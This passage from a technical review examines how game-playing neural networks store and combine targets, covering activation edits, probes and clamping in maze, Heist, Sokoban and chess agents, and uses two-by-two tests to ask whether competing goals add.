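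One possible reason is that the researchers picked channels with large effects of every kind, not just those related to the cheese. Channel 55 has three times the effect of channel 52 even when the cheese doesn't move. The measure also weights every square equally. Moving the cheese often doesn't change the sensible direction in a corridor, so a large shift at the decision square can be lost in the average. A reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it. The results at decision squares, 40 against 11 per cent, are more informative.

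In the table, moving the cheese adds 0.13 percentage points to the effect of replacing channel 55 and 0.38 points to the effect of replacing all eleven channels, so channel 55 alone has roughly a third of the joint effect. For the effects to add, the other ten would have to contribute 0.025 points each on average. Mini and colleagues don't give separate figures for those ten, but even those figures couldn't show whether the effects add, because the measure counts changes in either direction as positive. Two swaps that push the mouse in opposite directions would appear not to add even if their effects on the logits summed exactly.

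### Redirecting the mouse with one number

A more direct intervention is to write a new cheese location into the network. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square, and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. Cheese normally produces values of about 0.6 in this channel, so the edited value was roughly nine times the normal one. The researchers chose 5.5 by trying various values on one maze, seed 0.

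The method works best for squares near the path from the mouse's start to the top-right corner. In seed 0, it is reliable in the top half of the maze but less so in the bottom half. For large mazes, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would succeed 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right.

The effect of an edit depends on the channel. The same edit has very similar effects in channels 55 and 88, but in channel 42 it affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues also found evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

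To compare edits, they computed a *normalised path probability* for each target square. If the shortest path to the square has *n* steps and the policy gives the correct actions probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The score is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so long paths don't score lower just because they have more steps. The researchers removed the cheese from each maze, aimed the edit at every free square in turn and averaged the scores. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0.

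The average gain of 0.048 from ten extra channels is small, but it could reflect quite a large change at decision squares, because a large change in the probability of one step can have little effect on the score. In an invented example, the mouse follows a path of 20 steps, taking 19 of them correctly with probability 0.95 and the one important turning with probability 0.05. It will almost never reach the target, yet the score is 0.82. Raising the probability at the turning from 0.05 to 0.95 raises the score only to 0.95.

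Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms beyond the eleven channels. That is probably right, but the edits could instead fall short because they change only one activation in each channel, while real cheese changes a whole block. Copying the eleven complete grids from a run with cheese on the target would separate the two explanations. All the information that reaches the later layers passes through these 128 channels, so any remaining shortfall would have to come from the other 117.

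### Do copies of one signal add?

The scores of 0.647 and 0.695 alone aren't enough to determine whether the channels' effects add, because the edits differed in size as well as in the number of channels changed. The two-by-two test would need edits of the same size throughout, but channel 55 received +5.5 when edited alone and only +1.0 when edited with the others.

A third version of the edit applied +2.3 to seven of the eleven channels, and its success fell between that of the other two versions.

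| Channels edited | Size of each edit | Total added | Rank by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Third |
| 7 | 2.3 | 16.1 | Second |
| 11 | 1.0 | 11.0 | First |

If the later layers added the signals with equal weights, the seven-channel edit should have been the strongest. Mini and colleagues also report that editing more channels works better than editing one, even when the single edit is larger, so strengthening the signal in one channel evidently does not have the same effect as spreading it across several.

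Several mechanisms could make eleven channels do only a little more than one. If the channels are *redundant*, a later layer needs the signal from only one of them, so the rest make little difference. If the response *saturates*, the signals do add, but a later unit soon reaches its limit, which could apply to their total or to each channel separately. If the channels have *overlapping pathways*, they share some later computations, so each new channel contributes only what the others don't already supply.

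The table gives invented values for the rise in L when a researcher edits two equally important channels. Here L is the logit of a step towards the target minus the logit of a step towards the corner. A small edit has size 0.4 and a large one has size 2. The redundant network passes on only the larger signal, up to a limit of 1. In the shared-limit case the limit is also 1, and in the separate-limits case each limit is 0.6. In the overlapping case, half of each signal takes a private route and the other half takes a common route, which passes on only the larger of the two halves. Every route has a limit of 0.5.

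| Mechanism | One small | Both small | One large | Both large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Saturation, shared limit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Saturation, separate limits | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pathways | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If the channels are redundant or share a limit, a large enough edit to one channel should have the same effect as an edit to both. In the maze network, larger edits to a single channel did not match the effect of editing many, which favours separate limits or overlapping pathways. Under separate limits, the channels add perfectly because each one's signal levels off before it combines with the other's. The maze result is therefore compatible with addition between channels.

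The evidence is not decisive. Channel 55 may also feed computations unrelated to cheese, and pushing its activation far outside the normal range could disrupt them before the cheese response reaches its limit. Large edits may also work through routes that the network doesn't normally use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes a dispute about whether some patches in language models act through such dormant parallel pathways.

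A grid of edits to two channels would tell these mechanisms apart. Each channel would be varied from zero to beyond its natural value of 0.6, with L recorded at the same decision square. Small edits matter most because their effects would add under either kind of saturation but not under redundancy. Overlap should also vary between pairs of channels, so channels 55 and 88 should interfere more than channels 55 and 42. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses a similar scale in language models, treating a standard ablation as one dose among many.

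Removing signals could also test whether the channels carry redundant copies or parts of a sum. Zeroing channel 55 only slightly reduced cheese-seeking, which is consistent with either explanation, since ten other copies could have remained or channel 55 could have supplied a small part of the sum. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to replace two channels with their cheese-free activations, separately and together. If the copies are redundant, removing both should reduce cheese-seeking by more than the two separate reductions combined. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) extends this idea to language models by removing a known set of components and looking for others that compensate. In the maze network, researchers could remove the cheese signal from the eleven known channels and then test whether any of the remaining 117 matter more.

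However, a component can compensate for an ablation without duplicating what was removed. In a well-studied language-model circuit for supplying a name, ablating the main components activates backups and also weakens other components that had been suppressing the name. Both changes reduce the effect of the ablation, but only the backups do the same job as the ablated components.

### Belief, desire and direction

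The commenter who questioned the talk of motivation was asking about channel 55, which may encode only where the cheese is. The editing results mostly support that reading. An edit changes which square attracts the mouse, but the mouse still tends to ignore targets far from the top-right path, as it does real cheese there. The network must therefore apply its preference for places near the corner after this layer, or in channels the edit doesn't change.

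The size of the edit is some evidence on the other side. An activation of 5.5 redirects the mouse more effectively than a natural value does, so the activation's strength matters as well as its location. But a single edited activation may need to be large only because the other ten channels don't indicate cheese there.

The distinction is hard to test through behaviour in this maze, because the agent is rewarded only for approaching the cheese. An agent trained to approach cheese when a light is green and avoid it when the light is red would have to use the same location for opposite responses. If a single edit to the location encoded in the channels changed both where the agent went under green and where it avoided going under red, those channels would hold something much closer to a belief about where the cheese is.

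Later in the same network, the signals look more like instructions to move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 follow-up, examined the last convolutional layer and found channels that push the mouse in particular directions, such as channel 121, which pushes it up. In 1,000 large mazes where the cheese was outside its training region and channel 121 was strongly active at the decision square, the mouse went up 95 per cent of the time. Up led to the cheese in only 39 per cent of these mazes and to the corner in the rest.

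Zeroing channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent in a set of smaller mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually unhelpful. Zeroing 16 important channels in another maze changed the policy considerably, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese. The follow-up proposes that the final layers combine many such pushes and that the mouse goes to the destination with the stronger total. This is close to the additive picture, but these experiments don't test whether the pushes sum. They suggest that this layer is a poor place to edit one goal, because the same channel pushes the mouse towards the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

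If the eleven earlier channels represent a belief about where the cheese is, there is no reason for their signals to add, because eleven indications that the cheese is on a certain square don't make the cheese eleven times as attractive. The small gain from editing them together is therefore weak evidence about whether the pull of the cheese adds to the pull of the corner. To test that at the level of channels, researchers would need to edit the cheese channels and a corresponding set for the corner, separately and together, but Mini and colleagues identified channels only for the cheese.

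## An agent whose targets share the same channels

The mouse looks only for cheese, so the maze networks can't show how one network stores several targets. A channel that tracks cheese might also track a key or a gem if the maze contained one. Jonathan Shock supervised a recent master's thesis at the University of Cape Town about an agent with four targets. Benjamin Sturgeon probably wrote it, since his profile on the funding site Manifund describes a master's degree with Shock on interpreting reinforcement learning models.

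The thesis concludes that the same channels in this network respond to all four targets, but at different strengths. If that is right, an engineer can't weaken just one target by turning down a separate set of channels.

### Three keys and a gem

The agent plays Heist, another game in the Procgen suite. It has to reach a gem in a maze, with zero to three locks in the way. Each lock opens with a key of the same colour, and the agent always needs the keys in the order blue, green, red.

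The researchers used a network with five convolutional layers instead of the usual 15, which left them less to analyse. Three fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. They trained the network for about 800 million steps with the same algorithm as the maze networks. This small network didn't learn the game from a few hundred fixed levels, so they had to generate new ones without limit. Its final average reward was 9.99 out of a maximum of 10.

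To see how the agent picks a target, the researchers built levels without locks, where it could go straight to the gem. It still fetched the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time.

### Changing only the object

The main experiment used a T-shaped maze, with the agent at the base and one object at the end of an arm. The researchers let the agent walk through the maze once. At every step, they made four versions of the picture that differed only in the object, which was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. They recorded the network's activations for each version, so any difference in activations must come from the object.

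They then averaged each channel's activations over its whole grid, which gives four curves per channel, one for each object. In the channels where the objects made the most difference, the curves rose and fell together but at different heights. The average correlation between curves was 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a.

All four curves sit at different heights in the same channel, which is better evidence for shared channels than the correlations are. The correlations would be high even without sharing, because most of each picture, and so most of the average activation, is the same in all four versions. A channel that ignored the object completely would have a correlation of 1, and so would one that detected only the blue key, if the key raised its average by the same amount at every step.

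Averaging over the grid also hides where the difference comes from. In a channel with 100 grid positions, an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere gives the same average as an activation of 0.1 at every position. A higher curve could therefore mean a stronger response at the object or a response that covers more of the maze.

### Why one level can't hold two strengths

Suppose the network stored its target as the level of a single channel, with 1 for blue, 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for the gem, and the later layers steered the agent toward whichever object matched that level. Redirecting the agent to green would mean adding 1 if it was pursuing blue but subtracting 1 if it was pursuing red, so no single steering vector could make it favor green in every situation.

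The two-by-two test would also fail badly. In this invented example, the agent first pursues the blue key, and L is the logit of a step towards the green key minus the logit of a step towards the blue key.

| Edit | Level | Target | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Blue | −3 |
| Add 1 (to get green) | 2 | Green | 3 |
| Add 2 (to get red) | 3 | Red | 0 |
| Both | 4 | Gem | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − 3 − 0 − 3 = −6. Trying to make the agent pursue both green and red more strongly would send it to the gem instead. The two strengths can't be set independently because the channel holds only one number.

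Sharing channels doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose two channels have levels of (2, 1) for the blue key and (1, 2) for the green key. Both channels respond to both keys, but a later layer can still calculate blue's strength as (2*x* − *y*)/3 and green's as (2*y* − *x*)/3, where *x* and *y* are the channels' levels. Adding (2, 1) to the channels raises blue's strength by 1 and leaves green's unchanged. The targets are bound to interfere only if the activations have fewer independent directions than there are targets, as when all the channels rise and fall together. The curves from the T-shaped maze can't show whether this is the case, because they describe each channel separately.

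### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the overall level of activation encodes the target, shifting that level should change where the agent goes. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms. They added the same number, or *offset*, to every activation in a layer and recorded which object the agent collected first.

| Layer | Offset | Object collected first |
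|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The agent more often failed to collect anything at extreme offsets, but it could still mostly navigate. Vectors built like the cheese vector to steer the agent towards or away from a particular object were much less effective. This is discouraging for Wei's plan to subtract a key vector in a different game.

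The layers can differ in the sign of the offset they need as well as its size. Steering the agent to the red key takes a negative offset in conv4a but a positive one in conv2a. No offset in conv4a made the agent take the gem first more than about 3 per cent of the time, but the best offset in conv1a, the first layer, did so 50 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that an edit this early takes effect before the network has computed its target, and so bypasses the learned order. They also concede that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

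The offsets in conv4a do not look like adjustments to separate goals. Making the green and red edits together means adding 4.8 and subtracting 5.8, for a net offset of −1.0. The green edit alone lowers the log-odds that the agent takes the blue key first from 2.6 to −2.8 or less, and the red edit alone lowers them to about −0.1 or less. If these effects added, the agent would take the blue key first less than 0.5% of the time with both edits. But such a small net offset seems likely to have little effect, in which case the agent would still take the blue key first most of the time.

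The researchers varied each object's position within its arm, but they may have kept each object in the same arm throughout. If so, an offset that simply pushed the agent upwards would look like one that made it seek the object at the top. Moving the objects between arms would rule this out, and the researchers did that in a later experiment, though with a different kind of edit.

### A map of places still to visit

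To find out why the activation level correlates with the target, the researchers tracked it through complete episodes. In many channels, the average activation jumps each time the agent collects something. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rises from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end.

In maps of individual channels, strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze where the agent still has to go. The jumps occur because the activations around an object go from strongly negative to nearly zero when the agent collects it.

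The researchers call this *spatial gating*. They tested it by holding the activations in a chosen region at zero, which is called clamping. When they clamped three arms of the cross-shaped maze, including the one with the blue key, the agent went to the green key in the fourth arm. This kind of clamping redirected the agent every time, although the walls hadn't changed and it could have walked into any arm. Since zero is an ordinary value for these channels, this is better evidence of how the network normally works than the offsets are.

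The researchers then moved the objects between arms. The agent still avoided the clamped arms, whatever they contained, so the edit acts on a place rather than a type of object. To find the smallest set of channels they needed to clamp, the researchers started with all 32 and left out those that made no difference. Clamping 13 was enough to keep the agent out every time. Leaving one more unclamped lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

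The other 19 channels may still matter. If the agent entered an arm only when two channels both marked it, clamping either one would keep the agent out, so the search would retain only one of them. As in the earlier AND circuit, ablating the second channel after the first would appear to do nothing.

The thesis describes the negative activations as marking places worth visiting, but also as suppressing future targets until their turn comes, and the two descriptions don't fit together well. The results favour the first. If the negative activations were suppressing the green key, they should fade around it once the agent had taken the blue key, but they fade around the blue key instead. Clamping a region to zero should also release a target if the activations were suppressing it, but the agent stays away.

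So the channels seem to hold a map of places still to visit. This map alone can't explain the order of the visits, because at the start of a level it marks all the remaining objects, yet the agent nearly always picks blue first. The order must come from some other part of the network or from differences in how strongly the objects are marked.

It is also unclear how negative activations could have this effect. If the next step is a rectifier, clamping a negative activation to zero would change nothing later in the network, because the rectifier outputs zero either way. The effect would then have to come from clamping positive activations in the same region. Clamping the negative and positive activations separately would show which the agent depends on.

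The clamping result is more encouraging than the offsets for anyone hoping to edit one target alone. The targets are separated by location, so clamping one arm can make the agent ignore the object there without affecting the other arms. But the engineer has to know where the blue key is, and the clamp also hides anything else in that place. The cheese vector has a similar limitation.

Even so, the effects of two clamps probably don't add. If the agent sticks strictly to its usual order, this should happen in the cross-shaped maze:

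| Arms clamped | First target |
|---|---|
| None | Blue |
| Green key's arm | Blue |
| Blue key's arm | Green |
| Both | Red |

Clamping the green key's arm changes the agent's target only when the blue key is unavailable. Clamping the arms one at a time and in pairs would reveal this pattern, but clamping three at once can't, because it leaves the agent with only one candidate target.

The map also suggests an explanation for the offsets. Activations are very negative early in a level and less so later, so a positive offset may make the network respond as though the blue key had already gone. In channel 18, adding 4.8 to the starting average of −12.6 gives −7.8, which is well within the range the channel passes through in an episode, while subtracting 5.8 gives −18.4, which is not. This may be one reason the red key was harder to steer towards, although the researchers attribute this to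 the red key always coming last in training.

If the researchers' explanation is right, larger positive offsets should lead the agent to the red key and then to the gem. In conv2a, red does peak at a slightly lower offset than the gem, but in conv4a the best offset for red is negative. The researchers don't know why a negative offset would lead to the red key at all, and speculate about some sort of wraparound. An offset is also a crude imitation of progress, because it raises the activations everywhere, while collecting a key raises them mainly around that key. The researchers accept that offsets may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one it normally uses.

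### Reading the target from each layer

The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object the agent was currently pursuing and which direction it should move. The fc layers are the three after the convolutional layers.

| Accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
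| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

They think the convolutional layers identify the target and the later layers turn it into a movement. The results support the first claim better than the second. Accuracy for the object is very high from conv2a to conv4a and then declines. Accuracy for direction is only 3.7 percentage points higher at fc2 than at conv3a, and it falls between those layers.

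The probe's failures at either end of the network are weak evidence that the information is missing there. Although the probe on the whole of conv1a did no better than guessing, the researchers found individual channels in that layer that detect particular objects with over 90 per cent accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The probe could have used those channels and ignored the rest, so it probably failed more because of how the researchers trained it than because of what the layer contains. At the other end, fc3 feeds directly into the agent's choice of action, and the agent wins nearly every level, so fc3 must contain usable information about direction even though this probe couldn't find it.

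The detectors in conv1a also qualify the main conclusion, because they show that the network has separate channels for some of its targets in its first layer and mixes them afterwards. But a first-layer detector for a blue key may be little more than a detector for blue. Turning it down would stop the network from detecting the key rather than weaken the agent's goal of reaching it.

### Searching for hidden features

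The probes identify which of the four targets is present 99.3 per cent of the time from a weighted sum of activations, so the activations for different targets must differ in a consistent way. They could differ only in overall level, or each target could have its own direction, as in the example with levels of (2, 1) and (1, 2).

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network used to find such directions. It learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of *features* from a large set, with only a few active at a time. If each target had its own direction, we would expect the autoencoder to learn a feature for each target.

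The researchers trained five autoencoders on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, the agent's performance was 102 per cent of the original for conv3a and 99.6 per cent for conv4a. But they did not find a separate feature for each target. The features behaved much like the original channels and responded to several objects at different levels.

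They checked this in a maze with the four objects at the ends of different arms. They set one channel to a chosen value at a single grid position and watched where the agent went. Setting the same channel to different values could send the agent to different objects. The same was true of individual autoencoder features.

This is some evidence that the targets share a code, but the autoencoder may just be copying the layer. With this many features, it can reproduce a layer almost perfectly by using one feature for each channel's positive values and another for its negative values, and those features would behave like channels. Training penalises having many features active at once, which discourages copying to a degree that depends on the strength of the penalty. The nearly perfect reconstruction would be more impressive if only a handful of features were active at each position.

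These autoencoders also processed one grid position at a time, so if the network distinguishes a blue key from a green one by the shape of the activated area, no single feature would show it. The researchers acknowledge that most of the values that redirected the agent were beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The interventions therefore show how the later layers would respond to values they hardly ever receive.

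### Are the keys goals?

The blue key was only ever a means of reaching the gem, but it is a goal by the behavioural definition, because the agent competently heads for it in many different mazes. These include mazes without locks, where the key is useless.

But the keys relate to each other differently from the cheese and the corner. In training, the locks fix the order, so the agent never has to choose between the blue and green keys. It needs to track how far it has got and what comes next, and a single quantity that rises as it progresses is a sensible way to store that. Switching from one target to the next is also what earns reward. The agent arguably has one goal, finishing the level, and the keys are stages of it. The cheese and the corner have no such order, and at a decision square the mouse must give up one to approach the other.

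We can therefore learn little from the Heist agent about whether competing goals add. But it does show that a network can steer competently towards several targets without separate channels for each one in the layers that track what to do next. An engineer can't assume that each of an agent's goals has its own part of the network.

The researchers suggest that training on several targets may produce a different kind of representation from training on one, since Mini and colleagues found dedicated cheese channels in a network whose only target was cheese. Other differences between the studies complicate this comparison. The Heist network has a third as many convolutional layers and trained on an unlimited supply of levels. Mini and colleagues looked for positive activations at the cheese's location, whereas much of the Heist analysis uses averages over whole channels. Also, when cheese is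 the only target, a channel that responds to anything worth reaching would look exactly like a channel for cheese.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to other agents. It comes from one game and one small network, and mostly from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The researchers confirmed that the map of negative activations appears at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drift as training continues, so the same 13 channels may not work at those checkpoints.

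Changing the training would separate the effect of having several targets from the effect of having them in a fixed order. For example, each level could contain two keys of different colours, with different rewards, and end when the agent took either one. The agent would then have to choose between keys from the start. If it still stored the keys as different activation levels of the same channels, the fixed order in Heist could not be the reason for the sharing. If each key had its own channels, researchers could run the two-by-two test on the pair.

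## Probes and plan edits in Sokoban and chess networks

The probes on the Heist agent could identify its current target almost perfectly, but they couldn't show what the network does when two targets compete. Studies of networks that play chess or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, come closer to showing this because researchers have edited the activations as well as reading them. The competing options in these networks are routes, moves or ways of judging a position. They all serve one fixed goal, such as solving the puzzle or winning the game, so these studies can only suggest how competing goals might interact.

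### What a probe has to beat

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. If an agent will never step on 80 per cent of a board's squares, a probe that answers "never" for every square is right 80 per cent of the time without having learned anything. *Macro F1* is a fairer score. The F1 for each possible answer combines two measures, how often the probe is right when it gives that answer and the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average over all the answers. With five possible answers, the probe that always answers "never" scores 0.89 for that answer and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is only 0.18.

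A probe can also score well because the answer is easy to read from the network's input. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained the same kind of probe on the network's input to see how much the network's computation added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, because a probe that can use 16,384 activations might fit almost anything.

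Another useful comparison is an untrained copy of the network. Even random layers spread the input over many more numbers, which gives a probe more features to use. No layer can add information that was missing from the input, so a probe measures how easily a simple model can extract the information. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but a linear probe could extract almost none of it.

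A low probe score can also mislead. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that activates wherever the opponent's queen can be captured. A probe limited to a few activations might cover only the squares where this usually happens and miss the rest, so it could score low even though the channel fully encodes whether the queen can be captured.

A probe that beats every baseline may still detect something that only correlates with what the network uses. Changing the input often can't settle this, because changing one concept also changes another. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may push them outside their normal range. Linear probes also don't separate overlapping features, as *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) points out for a network that plays the board game Othello.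 Accurate probes for two goals would therefore not show whether anyone could change one goal without changing the other.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with three layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board. The layers keep a memory between moves. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*.

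For every square, probes were trained to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. The simplest probes use only the 32 activations at that square.

These probes scored far higher than probes that read the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly improved their scores, although it helped the raw-board probes considerably. So the network seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

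The raw board is a fairly weak baseline. A probe that is given one square of the board has no information about the walls and boxes elsewhere, while the activations at that square can draw on the whole board. Even untrained layers would mix in some of that information. Tracking the agent through training gives better evidence. Bush and colleagues fitted new probes after every million steps of the first 50 million, and the scores rose mostly near the beginning. The agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time appeared as the scores rose.

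To give the agent that extra time, the researchers made it stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of a level. The plan that the probes decoded became more accurate over those ticks. In levels designed so that an obvious first push would block a corridor, the agent needed more time for longer corridors. It could immediately solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, but needed three extra steps to solve that share at length 14. In the decoded plans, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance, and the agent then abandoned the bad push.

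The probes decode a plan, a prediction of what the agent will do to solve the level. The goal is the same whichever path the agent takes.

### Editing both halves of a plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses this plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without edits, it chose the short option.

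A probe has 32 weights for each answer, and each set of weights also serves as a steering vector. To discourage the short option, the researchers added the "never" vector to every square along it at each step. To encourage the long option, they added the vector for the correct direction at its first square, or at the box's starting square. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long option. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

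| Layer edited | Long path, probe vectors | Long path, random vectors | Long box route, probe vectors | Long box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Last | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because anything that disrupts the short path leaves only the long one. Their success rate also varied widely, with a mean of 27.8 per cent and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the last layer, where random vectors almost never produced the right behaviour.

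The edits also changed the decoded plan. After the researchers marked one square of the long path, the probes decoded arrows along the rest of it. The researchers hadn't edited those squares, so the network must have extended the path itself.

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues tested the encouraging half of the edit without the discouraging half. This worked less often, and the success rate fell much more for the agent's own path than for box routes. They suggest that the network relies more on avoiding squares marked "never" when planning the agent's path, and more on extending directions when planning box routes.

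They also varied the strength of the vectors and the number of squares marked along the long option, from none to three. Vectors had too little effect when they were too weak and pushed the activations outside their normal range when they were too strong. Marking more squares helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. The effect of an extra edit therefore depends on the strength of the others, although at high strengths this probably reflects damage to the network.

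We can't conclude from success rates that the two halves interact, even though they work better together. In the following invented case, L is the logit of the first step along the long path minus the logit of the first step along the short one.

| Edits | L | Takes the long path |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | No |
| Discourage the short path | −1 | No |
| Encourage the long path | −1 | No |
| Both | 2 | Yes |

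Each edit raises L by 3, and both together raise it by 6, so the interaction is zero. Neither edit alone changes the number of successes, but the two together succeed every time.

Another experiment in the same appendix comes closest to a full two-by-two test. It used 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. One edit added a plan for the agent to step into the corridor, another added a plan to push the box out of the way, and a third version made both edits. In the second layer, the edit to the agent's path worked very well, while the edit to the box's route did no better than random vectors. In the last layer, the edit to the box's route worked much better than the edit to the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network checks its plans for conflicts in the second layer or just after it, which would explain why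 an edit to the agent's path stops working after that point.

The outcome here is also the share of levels solved. Both edits push towards the same solution, so when one already solves a level, adding the other makes little difference.

### Rival routes suppress each other

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such a network chooses between routes. Their agent has the same design as the one Bush and colleagues studied and comes from an earlier project, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). They inspected all 96 of its channels and classed 59 as *path channels*, which hold the plan. A typical path channel is active at the squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by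 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

The network starts routes at the boxes and at the targets and extends them square by square until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a route and erase it. When two routes for the same box survive, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split, until only the direction with the stronger activation remains.

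The researchers demonstrated this in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were about equally active at first, but within a couple of steps the "down" channel had shut off the "right" channel. When they cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. The network therefore selects a route by suppressing the alternative. Part of this process is additive, because each channel's input is a weighted sum in which competing channels count negatively. But the network repeats this step and squashes the result each time, so a small difference in activity grows until only one route remains active.

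A hypothetical example shows how this affects the two-by-two test. At each tick, a channel's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus its rival's old value, kept between 0 and 1.

| Edits | Down, start | Right, start | Down, end | Right, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Weaken "down" | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Strengthen "right" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

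The two edits reverse the choice only when made together, as in the earlier race between two signals. Their interaction is −2, measured on the final value of "down" minus that of "right".

Some of the channels are not subject to this competition. If one box has to pass through a square now and another has to leave it in a different direction later, the network keeps the later push in a separate *long-term* channel. The first push's channel blocks the later push from entering the short-term channels until the agent has made the first push. The later push then moves in. This gating lets the network hold two incompatible instructions for one square without mixing them.

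The network doesn't always choose the better route. In Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter route scores higher. Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's memory to hold two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first with a strong activation, which in normal play is usually the shorter one.

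They compare these activations to a value function and call the network an example of an AI that has learned to optimise internally. Even on that reading, the activations rank ways to move a box and are weak evidence of which outcomes the agent pursues. The choice of which box to move next would be a closer parallel to the cheese and the corner, but the researchers can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes. They found path channels and mutual suppression in four more networks trained from different random seeds, although the suppression pattern was clearer in some than in others.

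Taufeeque and colleagues also compared editing the network's channels directly with using a probe's vector. They edited the network on 10,000 moves and counted how often it took a different action that they had chosen in advance. Editing the box channels directly worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe's vector. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. They conclude that the probes had mixed the channels that matter with others that merely correlate with them.

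Even direct edits to the channels for the agent's movement often failed, because those channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. That may be why Bush and colleagues were so successful at changing the agent's path. In their levels, the agent was choosing where to walk before it reached any boxes.

### Chess evaluations as weighted sums

Chess offers a more direct comparison with addition, because traditional chess programs score a position by adding up terms such as material and king safety. McGrath and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero's own evaluation looks like such a sum. The network gives each position a value *v* between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. They predicted it with

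*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*),

where the *c*s are human concepts, the *w*s are fitted weights and *b* is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If we convert *v* into an expected score between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets is half its log-odds, so the concepts add on much the same scale as L.

The first version used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. During training, the weights approached the piece values in chess textbooks. The second version used six terms from Stockfish 8, a traditional chess program. Material began to matter after about 16,000 of the million training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000.

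The description of this experiment covers the weights but doesn't report how closely the sum matches AlphaZero's values. A better-known figure from the same study, an r² above 0.75, measures how well a probe can read Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations, so it doesn't show how AlphaZero combines the terms.

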